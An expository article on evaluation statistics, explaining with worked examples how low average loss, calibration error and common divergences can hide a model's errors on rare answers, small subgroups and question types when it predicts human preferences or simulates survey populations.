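# Low loss and distributional fit: how aggregate scores in alignment hide errors in tails and subgroups

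## What a loss measures and what it leaves out

A loss measures how far a prediction fell from what actually happened. Researchers usually judge a predictive model by its aggregate loss, the average over all test cases, and a low average is good evidence that the model predicts well overall. Distributional fit, a related but separate property, is how closely a model's probabilities for the possible answers match how often people give those answers. A model can have a low average loss and still misstate rare answers or the views of a small group, because such errors add very little to the average.

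The difference matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because many alignment methods depend on models of human judgement. These methods commonly use such models in four ways.

A reward model is trained on records of which outputs people preferred, then used to score another model's outputs. Given two explanations of how vaccines work, it might score one 2.1 and the other 0.7. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts that gap of 1.4 into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or 80%, that a person prefers the higher-scoring explanation.

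A stated confidence is also a forecast. When a chatbot names Canberra as the capital of Australia with 90% confidence, the forecast is a 90% probability that the answer is correct, and the outcome is whether it is correct.

Preference prediction means estimating how likely people are to choose each of several answers. If six in ten readers prefer one summary to another, a good predictor gives it a 60% probability. Reward modelling is similar, but developers mostly use reward scores to select other outputs or train on them, whereas in preference prediction the probability is itself the intended output.

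Some researchers use models in place of survey or experiment participants. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) put survey questions to Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option. They asked how likely a random member of a US survey panel in 2019 was to have a retirement account. Jev gave 69.7%, while 56.4% of people in the survey had one.

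Each task has a reference distribution: the human answers, preferences or outcomes that the model should reproduce.

### Log loss, the Brier score and calibration

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. An answer at 90% costs 0.11, one at 50% costs 0.69 and one at 1% costs 4.6, in units that go by the name of nats. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so the same three forecasts cost 0.01, 0.25 and 0.98. The two losses part ways at the bottom of the scale. Log loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the Brier score stops at 1. (Some papers, Wu and Xiao's among them, sum the squared gaps over all the options, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question.)

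Both are proper scoring rules, losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses the linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes that 70% of people will say yes, her expected reward is 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so she does better by exaggerating.

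A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the cases to which it gives 40%, the event should happen about 40% of the time. A forecast that gives every case the overall average is calibrated, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), but it can still be very inaccurate.

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case in which logistic regression, a standard method that minimises log loss, is badly miscalibrated because the true probabilities move in steps and the method can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. They also prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs (reading every 40% as 35%, say) would lower its expected loss. A calibrated predictor can still give the same probability to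 cases whose true probabilities differ, since relabelling changes all of those cases together.

### The entropy floor

Write p(y) for the share of people who give answer y, and q(y) for the probability the model gives it. The expected log loss then splits in two:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The term −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of the human answers. It depends only on how much people disagree, and no predictor with the same information can have a lower loss. The remaining term is the excess loss, which a better model could remove. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference distribution to the model, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. When questions or people vary, both terms become averages over the inputs, as *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) sets out. Waghmare and Ziegel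 show that every proper scoring rule splits into its own entropy and divergence. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, these are p(1 − p) and (p − q)².

The total can mislead. Suppose people split 70/30 on a contested question and a model predicts 50/50, while on a lopsided question people split 95/5 and the model predicts 80/20.

| Question | Log loss | Entropy floor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
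| Contested (70/30, predicted 50/50) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Lopsided (95/5, predicted 80/20) | 0.292 | 0.199 | 0.094 |

The lopsided question has less than half the loss but more avoidable error. Gneiting and Raftery warn about this problem in weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are easier to predict, so scores from different sets of cases reflect both the difficulty of the cases and the forecaster's skill.

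The Brier score reverses the order of the two errors, with an excess of 0.040 on the contested question and 0.023 on the lopsided one. All proper scoring rules give a perfect forecast the best expected score, but they penalize other forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

In practice, evaluators usually don't know the entropy. A typical test case has one answer from one person, and Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) stress in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that an evaluator sees only the forecast and the outcome, never the true distribution. A log loss of 0.60 could mean that the model is nearly optimal, if the entropy is 0.59, or that it is poor, if the entropy is 0.40.

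Repeated answers to the same item help estimate the entropy of the labels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, a set of images that each have a distribution of human labels, so it can report both the log loss and the divergence, which differ only by the entropy of those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses human disagreement to estimate a related floor, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, for 28 emotion labels. The floor is lowest for rare emotions on which people agree and highest for common, ambiguous ones. These estimates need several answers per item, because entropy computed directly from the answers is too low on average when there are only a few and always zero when there is just one.

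Losses can still be used to compare models. Two models tested on the same cases with the same information have the same floor, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. This shows which model is closer to the reference distribution on average, but not whether either is close.

### How far off a slice can be

Suppose a researcher does know the excess loss, and it is small. A slice is a subset of the test cases that share some property of the input, the question or the people. If a slice makes up a fraction w of the cases, the overall excess e is a weighted average:

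e = w × (excess inside the slice) + (1 − w) × (excess elsewhere)

Neither excess can be negative, so the excess inside the slice can be as large as e/w, which happens when the model is perfect outside the slice.

Nats are easier to interpret when converted into total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences in probability, or the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) lists among its standard tools, this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the slice, the bound is √(e/(2w)). If the slice covers many different questions, the bound applies to the average distance across them.

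Take an overall excess of 0.01 nats, which most evaluations would treat as a very good fit:

| Slice's share of cases | Largest excess inside it (nats) | Bound on total variation distance | An error of roughly that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 50% of people, model gives 43% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 50% of people, model gives 40% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 50% of people, model gives 29% |
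| 1% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 80% of people, model gives 16% |

Once the slice falls to 0.5% of cases, the bound reaches 1, the largest value the distance can take, so it no longer limits the distance.

These are worst cases, since a model's error need not all fall in one group, but large errors within groups do happen. Wu and Xiao asked Jev whether people see men and women as similar in workplace abilities. For the population as a whole, the model's estimate was 61.3% and the survey figure was 63.3%. For men who described themselves as having traditional values, the estimate was 16% and the survey figure was 56%. An error of that size adds about 0.42 nats to the group's loss. If such a group made up 1% of a test set, the average loss would rise by only 0.004, which few people would investigate.

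### Rare answers

The same arithmetic hides errors even more when events are rare. Suppose something happens once in 1,000 cases and a model puts its chance at 1 in 100,000. The cases where it happens add 0.001 × ln 100, or 0.0046 nats, to the excess loss. The other cases subtract about 0.0010 because the model was more confident that nothing would happen. The total excess is about 0.0036 nats per case, roughly the same as for giving 46% to an answer that half of people choose. The excess Brier score is about one millionth.

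Over a million conversations, though, the model's estimate works out to 10 events and the true rate to 1,000. If the event is a user in crisis or a request for help with a weapon, that hundredfold error is what matters, but it barely changes the average loss.

Finite test sets make errors on rare events even harder to detect. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each case, there is a 37% chance that it never occurs in a sample of 1,000 cases. When it doesn't occur, a model that underestimates its probability scores better than the true probabilities would. Landsgesell and colleagues note that evaluating rare events can take very large samples even with a suitable score.

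### One person's answer and a group's distribution

Predicting what a particular person will answer is easy to confuse with reproducing how answers spread across a group. A model with exactly the right probabilities for every person would do both, since averaging those probabilities gives the share of the group that gives each answer. Real models fall short of that, and they can fail at either task.

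When people split 70/30 on a question and a model knows nothing else about them, predicting the majority answer for everyone makes it right 70% of the time but makes its simulated population unanimous. Drawing answers at random in 70/30 proportions reproduces the split but lowers individual accuracy to 58%. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports the same tension in the literature on simulated people, where better distribution matching can lower accuracy on single answers. It also describes a set of digital twins (models of specific individuals) that scored 0.717 on individual accuracy, 87.7% of the human ceiling, although their answers varied markedly less than those of the people they imitated.

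A model can also fit a group well and still predict its individual members poorly. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories in a day and the other 2,200. A model that is given only their demographic profiles cannot tell them apart, yet after calibration on human data it can still give an unbiased estimate for the population. In the survey benchmark of *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models reproduced the spread of a group's answers far more easily than they predicted individuals, and they did worse than simple statistical baselines at predicting individuals.

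A model's pooled answers may even match the population's only because its errors cancel. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size that choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates. The pooled shares are 50/50 for both the population and the model, so the total variation distance between them is zero, but within each group it is 0.6. Log loss would reveal the error, provided that the evaluator scores each person's answer against the prediction for that person's group. The average loss would then be 1.33 nats, nearly twice the 0.69 from predicting 50/50 for everyone.

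Cancellation also explains how a model can predict individuals more accurately while fitting the population worse. Suppose 50 of 100 people say yes. A model that gets 20 of the yes-sayers and 20 of the no-sayers wrong is 60% accurate and predicts exactly 50% yes. Correcting all the errors on the no-sayers raises accuracy to 80%, but the model now predicts 30% yes. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on four simulation tasks and found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. Accuracy on individuals generally rose as the models received more details about each person, but the fit to the population did not reliably improve. The fit also levelled off at around 50 to 100 simulated individuals, because a larger sample averages out noise but does not remove a shared bias.

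## One survey question scored by every measure

Suppose a city asks its residents how easy it is to get around, on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Group A makes up 90% of residents. Group B, the other 10%, has limited mobility and finds it much harder to get around. A model predicts the answers by giving every resident the same probabilities, equal to the citywide share of each answer.

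| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (90%) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Group B (10%) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.88 |
| Whole city, and the model's prediction for everyone | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.375 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 2.89 |

The model matches the distribution of answers for the city as a whole exactly, so every divergence in this section is zero at that level. Its average log loss is 1.502 nats. An evaluator without group labels would also calculate an entropy floor of 1.502 and conclude that no better prediction was possible. Knowing the groups lowers the floor to 1.451, which puts the model's loss about 0.05 nats above it. Group B gives a tenth of the answers but accounts for 86% of that excess.

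All of the divergences below show the error when the evaluator scores group B separately, but they weight it differently. Each also gives little or no weight to some other kind of error. As before, p(y) is the share of people who chose answer y, and q(y) is the model's probability for that answer.

### Total variation and the two directions of Kullback-Leibler divergence

The total variation distance from the previous section has this formula:

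TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

For group B the gaps between p(y) and q(y) are 0.36, 0.045, 0.225, 0.117 and 0.063, which makes the distance 0.405. About 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match group B's. For group A the distance is 0.045.

Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret, but it ignores the order of the answers. The distance is 0.1 whether a model moves a tenth of people from 1 to 2 or from 1 to 5. Total variation also adds no extra penalty for leaving out an answer entirely. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, although the model gives no weight to an opinion that one person in ten holds.

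Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model reflects the omission. This is the excess log loss of the previous section, Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)], and it becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody gives. In the opposite direction, the divergence is Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)]. The erased answer contributes nothing to this sum because the model gives it zero probability, and the total is only 0.12 nats. This direction becomes infinite when the model predicts an answer that nobody gives. Evaluators should therefore use the human-to-model direction to check for missing opinions and the model-to-human direction to check for invented ones.

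For group B the two directions give similar results, 0.446 nats from human to model and 0.414 from model to human. For the previous section's rare event, which happened once in 1,000 cases but to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 100,000, the human-to-model divergence is about four times the model-to-human divergence (0.0036 versus 0.0009 nats). Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warn that reversing the order could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which compares models with people on five-point questions, uses the human-to-model direction.

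Infinite values can also arise by accident. Researchers often estimate a model's probabilities by sampling its answers, and a rare answer may never appear in the sample. If even one person gave that answer, the estimated human-to-model divergence is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, but then the result depends on the constant.

### Jensen-Shannon and chi-square

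Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, m(y) = ½ [p(y) + q(y)]:

JS = ½ Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/m(y)] + ½ Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/m(y)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For group B it is 0.102 nats, or 0.147 bits. Some papers report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.384 when computed from the value in bits. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they used.

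Because the divergence has a ceiling, it penalizes missing answers only lightly. The model that predicts 70/30/0 scores 0.040 nats, and that number doesn't show that the model gives one answer zero probability. Like total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, the divergence also ignores the order of the answers.

Chi-square divergence squares each gap and divides it by one of the two shares:

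χ² = Σ [p(y) − q(y)]² / q(y)

The division makes errors on rare answers count for more. In the rare-event example, total variation is 0.00099, while chi-square with the model's share in the denominator is 0.098, about a hundred times as large. With the human share in the denominator, chi-square falls to 0.00098, and the hundredfold error is again hard to notice. Dividing by the model's share emphasizes rare answers that the model underestimates, while dividing by the human share emphasizes those it overestimates. Group B scores 1.19 with the model's share in the denominator and 0.93 with the human share.

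The result of one evaluation depended on whether it was scored by Jensen-Shannon divergence or chi-square. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six language models simulate a published survey of 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Each model produced ten simulated populations, which the researchers compared with the published percentages. The models were close to the experts by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most were far off by chi-square on the same answers, and their ranking changed markedly. The researchers explain that the models reproduced the overall shape of expert opinion but gave too much probability to options that few experts chose.

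Where the study specifies the direction of its chi-square, it divides by the human share, which makes the measure sensitive to a model overestimating a rare answer. Suppose 1% of experts choose an option and a model predicts 10%. The study converts both measures into scores on which 1 is a perfect match. The Jensen-Shannon score, 1 − JS, would be about 0.98, and the chi-square score, 1/(1 + χ²), would be 0.55.

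The chi-square result still needs some caution because the sample has only 20 experts. If 3% of all practitioners would choose an option, there is a 54% chance that nobody in a sample of 20 does. If nobody does, a model that correctly predicted 3% would have an infinite chi-square. Jensen-Shannon also does not always give a favorable score, since the same researchers found low agreement with practitioners by that measure when they simulated eight yearly industry surveys.

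### Distances that use the order of the answers

The 1-Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other by the shortest route. On a five-point scale it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

W₁ = |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + |P(3) − Q(3)| + |P(4) − Q(4)|

where P(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower and Q(k) is the model's equivalent. For group B the cumulative shares are 50%, 75%, 90% and 97%, and the model has 14%, 34.5%, 72% and 90.7%. The gaps add up to 1.008, so the average answer has to move by about one step. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, divide by the longest possible move, which would be four steps here, to get a value between 0 and 1. For group B that is 0.252.

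Under Wasserstein distance, moving a tenth of people from 1 to 2 counts as 0.1 and moving them from 1 to 5 counts as 0.4. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of opinion simulation, reports total variation and Wasserstein distance together because only Wasserstein accounts for the order of the answers. But Wasserstein distance has no meaning for unordered options such as bus, train and bicycle, and on a rating scale it assumes that all steps are the same size. It also stays small when a model never gives an answer but assigns its probability to neighbouring ones, so the 70/30/0 model is only 0.1 steps away from the group it misrepresents.

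The 1-Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish a wrong average from a wrong spread. If everyone answers 1 and the model predicts 3 for everyone, the distance is 2. If half of people answer 1, half answer 5, and the model again predicts 3 for everyone, the distance is also 2, even though the predicted average is correct.

Maximum mean discrepancy starts from a kernel, a function k that says how similar two answers are. *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) gives the squared discrepancy in the form that is easiest to calculate:

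MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X and X′ are two random human answers, Y and Y′ are two random model answers, and E means the average. If the human and model distributions are the same, a human answer is on average as similar to a model answer as to another human answer, and the terms cancel. With the Gaussian kernel exp[−(x − y)²/2], similarity is 1 for identical answers, 0.61 for neighbouring answers and almost 0 for opposite ends of the scale. For group B the three averages are 0.580, 0.515 and 0.434, so the squared discrepancy is about 0.23 and its square root about 0.48.

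The kernel determines which errors the discrepancy can detect. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that Gaussian kernels are "characteristic", meaning the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, lacks this property and reduces the discrepancy to the difference between the two means. Under that kernel, a model that predicted everyone in group A would answer 3 would have a discrepancy of zero.

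| Measure | Whole city | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Kullback-Leibler, human to model (nats) | 0 | 0.008 | 0.446 |
| Kullback-Leibler, model to human (nats) | 0 | 0.009 | 0.414 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.102 |
| Chi-square, model's share in the denominator | 0 | 0.015 | 1.186 |
| Chi-square, human share in the denominator | 0 | 0.019 | 0.933 |
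| 1-Wasserstein (scale steps) | 0 | 0.112 | 1.008 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Gaussian kernel) | 0 | 0.053 | 0.477 |

Maximum mean discrepancy is most useful for whole questionnaires. Suppose half of people say yes to both of two questions and half say no to both, while a model answers each question by tossing a coin. The model matches the 50/50 split on each question, but half of its simulated people say yes to one and no to the other, which no real person does. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) accordingly uses Jensen-Shannon for the answers to each question and maximum mean discrepancy for respondents' answers as a whole.

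Another way to look for such errors is to train a classifier to tell real questionnaires from simulated ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this for 37 language models that had filled in a 68-item workplace survey. Their simple classifier separated every model's questionnaires from the human ones, with a median score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

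### Location, spread and shape

The 2-Wasserstein distance averages the squared moves instead of the moves themselves, then takes the square root. Its square splits exactly into three parts, as Yang and Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation*, set out:

W₂² = (μ_p − μ_q)² + (σ_p − σ_q)² + 2σ_p σ_q (1 − ρ)

μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the quantile correlation. To calculate ρ, sort each set of answers from lowest to highest and take the correlation between the two sorted sets. The three terms measure errors of location, spread and shape. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) contains a proof and notes that ρ equals 1 when the distributions differ only in their means and standard deviations.

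For group B the squared distance is 1.378. Location contributes 1.016, because the model's average is a full step too high. Spread contributes 0.003, because the standard deviations are close, at 1.09 for people and 1.15 for the model. The remaining 0.359 comes from shape, because half of group B is at the bottom of the scale while the model's answers form a hump in the middle. In the case where people are split between 1 and 5 and the model always predicts 3, the squared distance is 4, all from spread.

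On a short scale, location and shape are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A group whose average is close to 1 has little room for lower answers, so its answers bunch up at that end and the distribution becomes lopsided. Some of the error that the formula assigns to shape therefore comes from the difference in location. An evaluator also can't split Kullback-Leibler divergence in a similar way. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) develops related splits for other distances but notes that its method does not extend to that divergence.

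Many papers check spread separately with a variance ratio (the model's variance divided by the human variance) or the equivalent ratio of standard deviations. A value below 1 indicates variance compression, meaning that simulated answers vary less than human ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports a median standard-deviation ratio of 0.63 across the questions of one large dataset. But a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of a good fit. For group B, the standard-deviation ratio is 1.05, and the model is still wrong about 40% of the group's answers.

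### How much group membership explains

Eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, compares groups directly:

η² = Σ w_g (μ_g − μ)² / σ²

Eta-squared is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between groups, η² = Σ_g w_g(μ_g − μ)² / σ², where w_g is group g's share of the population, μ_g is its mean answer, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance for the whole population. It is 0 when all groups have the same mean and 1 when group membership fully determines the answer. In the city, the variance between groups is 0.113 and the total variance is 1.311, so eta-squared is 0.086. For the model it is 0, because the model gives both groups the same distribution.

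*When Synthetic Users Fail* subtracts the human value from the model's. The result here is −0.086, which means the model understates a real difference between groups. A positive result would mean the model exaggerates how much group membership matters.

Eta-squared needs numeric answers, and it depends only on group averages and the total variance. If everyone in one group answers 3 and another group splits evenly between 1 and 5, eta-squared is zero. Cramér's V, which the same benchmark uses as a check, doesn't need numeric answers. With two groups, it is the square root of the average chi-square divergence between each group's answers and the pooled answers. With more groups, the average is first divided by one less than the number of groups or of possible answers, whichever is smaller. For the city, V is 0.36 among people and 0 in the model.

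Neither statistic shows which group holds which view. In the previous section's example, people in two equal groups chose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and the model swapped the rates. Eta-squared is 0.36 for both the people and the model, so the difference is zero even though the model is wrong about both groups. An evaluator needs the distance within each group to detect the swap.

### Correlation and concordance

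Researchers often test a model on many questions and report the correlation between human and model averages. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of averages divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it is unaffected by offset and scale. Suppose the human averages on five questions are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and the model's are 2.75, 2.875, 3, 3.125 and 3.25. The correlation is 1, although the model's averages are only a quarter as far apart as the human ones. The correlation would also be 1 for a model whose averages were all one point too high. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order, would also be 1 in both cases.

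Lin's concordance coefficient penalises both errors:

ρ_c = 2 cov(x, y) / [σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²]

Concordance is 0.25/(0.5 + 0.031), or about 0.47, for the model with the compressed averages, and 1/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.50, for the model that is one point too high. It equals 1 only when every average matches. Because it uses only the averages, a model could score 1 even if all of its simulated people gave the same answer to each question.

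A high correlation across questions is also weak evidence that a model can tell people apart. Some questions get higher answers from almost everyone, so a model that predicts higher answers on those questions will correlate well with each person's answers even if it makes the same predictions for everybody. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between human and model averages over 133 questions. They then subtracted each question's average from the answers and the predictions, leaving only the differences between people. The best of the released model settings explained 4.4% of the remaining variation.

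Divergences compare sets of answers without regard to who gave them, so they can't detect this failure. Yang and Chen prove that the 2-Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size is at most the root-mean-square error of the paired predictions. The two are equal only if the predictions put people in the right order. Shuffling a model's predictions among the respondents would leave every divergence unchanged but destroy any ability to predict individuals.

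### The noise floor

With real data, even a perfect model would not score zero, because the human shares come from a sample. The answers of ten people drawn at random from group A would differ from the group's true shares by a total variation distance of 0.23 on average. That is five times the model's error for that group. Hong and colleagues argue that intermediate values of Kullback-Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance are hard to interpret without a baseline.

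To estimate the noise floor, the researcher splits the human respondents into two random halves, measures the distance between them and repeats this many times. If a model is no further from the human data than the halves usually are from each other, the measure can't distinguish the model's answers from those of another sample of people.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) applied this method to 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world and the other compared gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its sampling or reasoning settings, the demographic details in the prompt and how the questions were presented. The distances below are 1-Wasserstein distances with each scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the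 brackets give the central 95% of results.

| Scale | Between halves of the human data (2,000 splits) | Between simulated and human data |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.36) |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) |

The average simulation was two to four times as far from the human data as the halves were from each other. But the ranges overlap, so by this measure some set-ups were as close to the human data as one half was to the other. The comparison slightly favors the models because each half had only about 42 people, while the simulations and the full human sample had up to 85 each. A perfect simulation should therefore have scored roughly 30% below the floor.

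Doing well on one measure did not guarantee doing well on another. For the just-world scale, set-ups that ranked people more accurately also tended to fit the distribution better, but Cummins found no such link for the gut-feelings scale. Set-ups that fit the distribution well on one scale did not reliably do so on the other.

The sample was too small for the correlation between the two scales to separate the typical simulation from real people. The correlation was 0.26 among people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. The simulations' median error was 0.26, close to the floor of 0.24 that Cummins found by using one half of the human data to estimate the correlation in the other half.

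For similarity scores, where higher is better, the equivalent baseline is a ceiling. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, the best language model scored 0.81 out of 1 for resemblance to the human survey data. Real answers from the same 100 people the models were imitating scored 0.89, so the best model fell short by 0.08 rather than 0.19. A statistical model that used no language model scored 0.82.

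Hong and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. They pool the human and model answers, then repeatedly reassign them at random to two sets of the original sizes and recalculate the distance. If the real distance exceeds nearly all of the reshuffled ones, they reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 contentious questions, the chi-square version of their test rejected it on at least 75% of questions in every demographic group. A rejection shows that a difference exists but not that it is large. With a few thousand respondents, a test would reject the city model for group A, where the error is only 0.045. The noise floor is more informative here because the evaluator can see how far the model's error exceeds it.

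### Scoring the worst slice

An evaluator who has measured each group separately still has to decide what to report. Weighting the groups by size gives the city model an average total variation distance of 0.081, while weighting them equally gives 0.225. The worst-slice score, which is the largest distance for any group, is 0.405. Wu and Bodhwani argue that the choice should depend on the claim the researcher wants to make. The size-weighted average suits a claim about the typical resident, but a claim that the model works for every group needs the worst-slice score.

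Worst-slice scores are especially vulnerable to noise. Among dozens of groups, the one with the largest distance may just be the one with the fewest respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models with 63 demographic groups, some with as few as ten people. They resampled each group's answers 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for its distance. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 for the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ranked the groups by the lower end of the interval, so a group counted as badly served only if even a cautious estimate of its distance was large. However, a small group that a model seriously misrepresents can miss the top of this list because too few of its members answered the survey.

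## Confidence that is calibrated overall and wrong by type of question

In the city survey, the model was wrong for a group of people. A chatbot's stated confidence can instead be wrong for a type of question, such as questions in Hindi or about computer security. The standard measure of calibration can miss such errors completely because it groups answers only by stated confidence.

That measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

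ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 400 answers, of which 300 are right, and 60% to another 600, of which 360 are right. The first bin is off by 0.05 and the second has no error, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

Because the ECE sorts answers into bins with hard edges, a tiny change in confidence can change it a lot. Suppose a quiz is half history and half geography, and a model gets all the history right and all the geography wrong. If it gives 50% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero. If it gives 50.1% to history and 49.9% to geography, the answers fall into different bins and the ECE rises to 0.499. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a smoothed version, smECE, that avoids this jump. It replaces the bins with a weighted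 average over answers of similar confidence, in which the closest count most. Both sets of forecasts then score close to zero, so smECE, like the ECE with 50% confidence throughout, fails to show the difference between history and geography.

### Opposite errors at the same confidence

Suppose half the questions on a quiz are easy and half are hard. A model answers 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly, and it states a confidence of 0.7 for every question. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is 0.2 too low on the easy questions and 0.2 too high on the hard ones. Its Brier score is 0.21, and would fall to 0.17 if it stated 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones.

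The missing 0.04 has its own term in the Brier score. Write η for the true probability that an answer is correct, f for the stated confidence, and μ(f) for the accuracy among all answers with that confidence. Then

expected Brier score = E[η(1 − η)] + E[(f − μ(f))²] + E[(μ(f) − η)²]

The first term is the entropy floor. The second is the calibration loss, which depends on the gaps that ECE measures. The third is the grouping loss, which is the loss added by giving the same confidence to questions with different chances of being answered correctly.

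| Stated confidence | ECE | Floor | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everything | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 for everything | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 for easy, 0.5 for hard | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 for easy, 0.45 for hard | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1725 |

The forecaster in the last row has a worse ECE than the one in the first row but is far more useful. Somebody who acts only on answers with at least 60% confidence would act on every answer from the first forecaster, and half of those answers are coin tosses. With the last forecaster, the same rule selects exactly the easy questions.

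The Brier score does include the grouping loss, but an evaluator who doesn't know η can't separate it from the floor.

### What a low loss guarantees

Training on a proper loss does limit the calibration term. Błasiok and colleagues extend their result about relabelling a model's outputs to cover models that are only nearly calibrated. Their post-processing gap is the largest fall in the Brier score that relabelling can achieve when the size of the adjustment changes no faster than the confidence.

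They relate this gap to the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of (y − f) × h(f). Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h is any gradual function with values between −1 and 1. (Despite the similar name, this is a different measure from smECE.) Their theorem is

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

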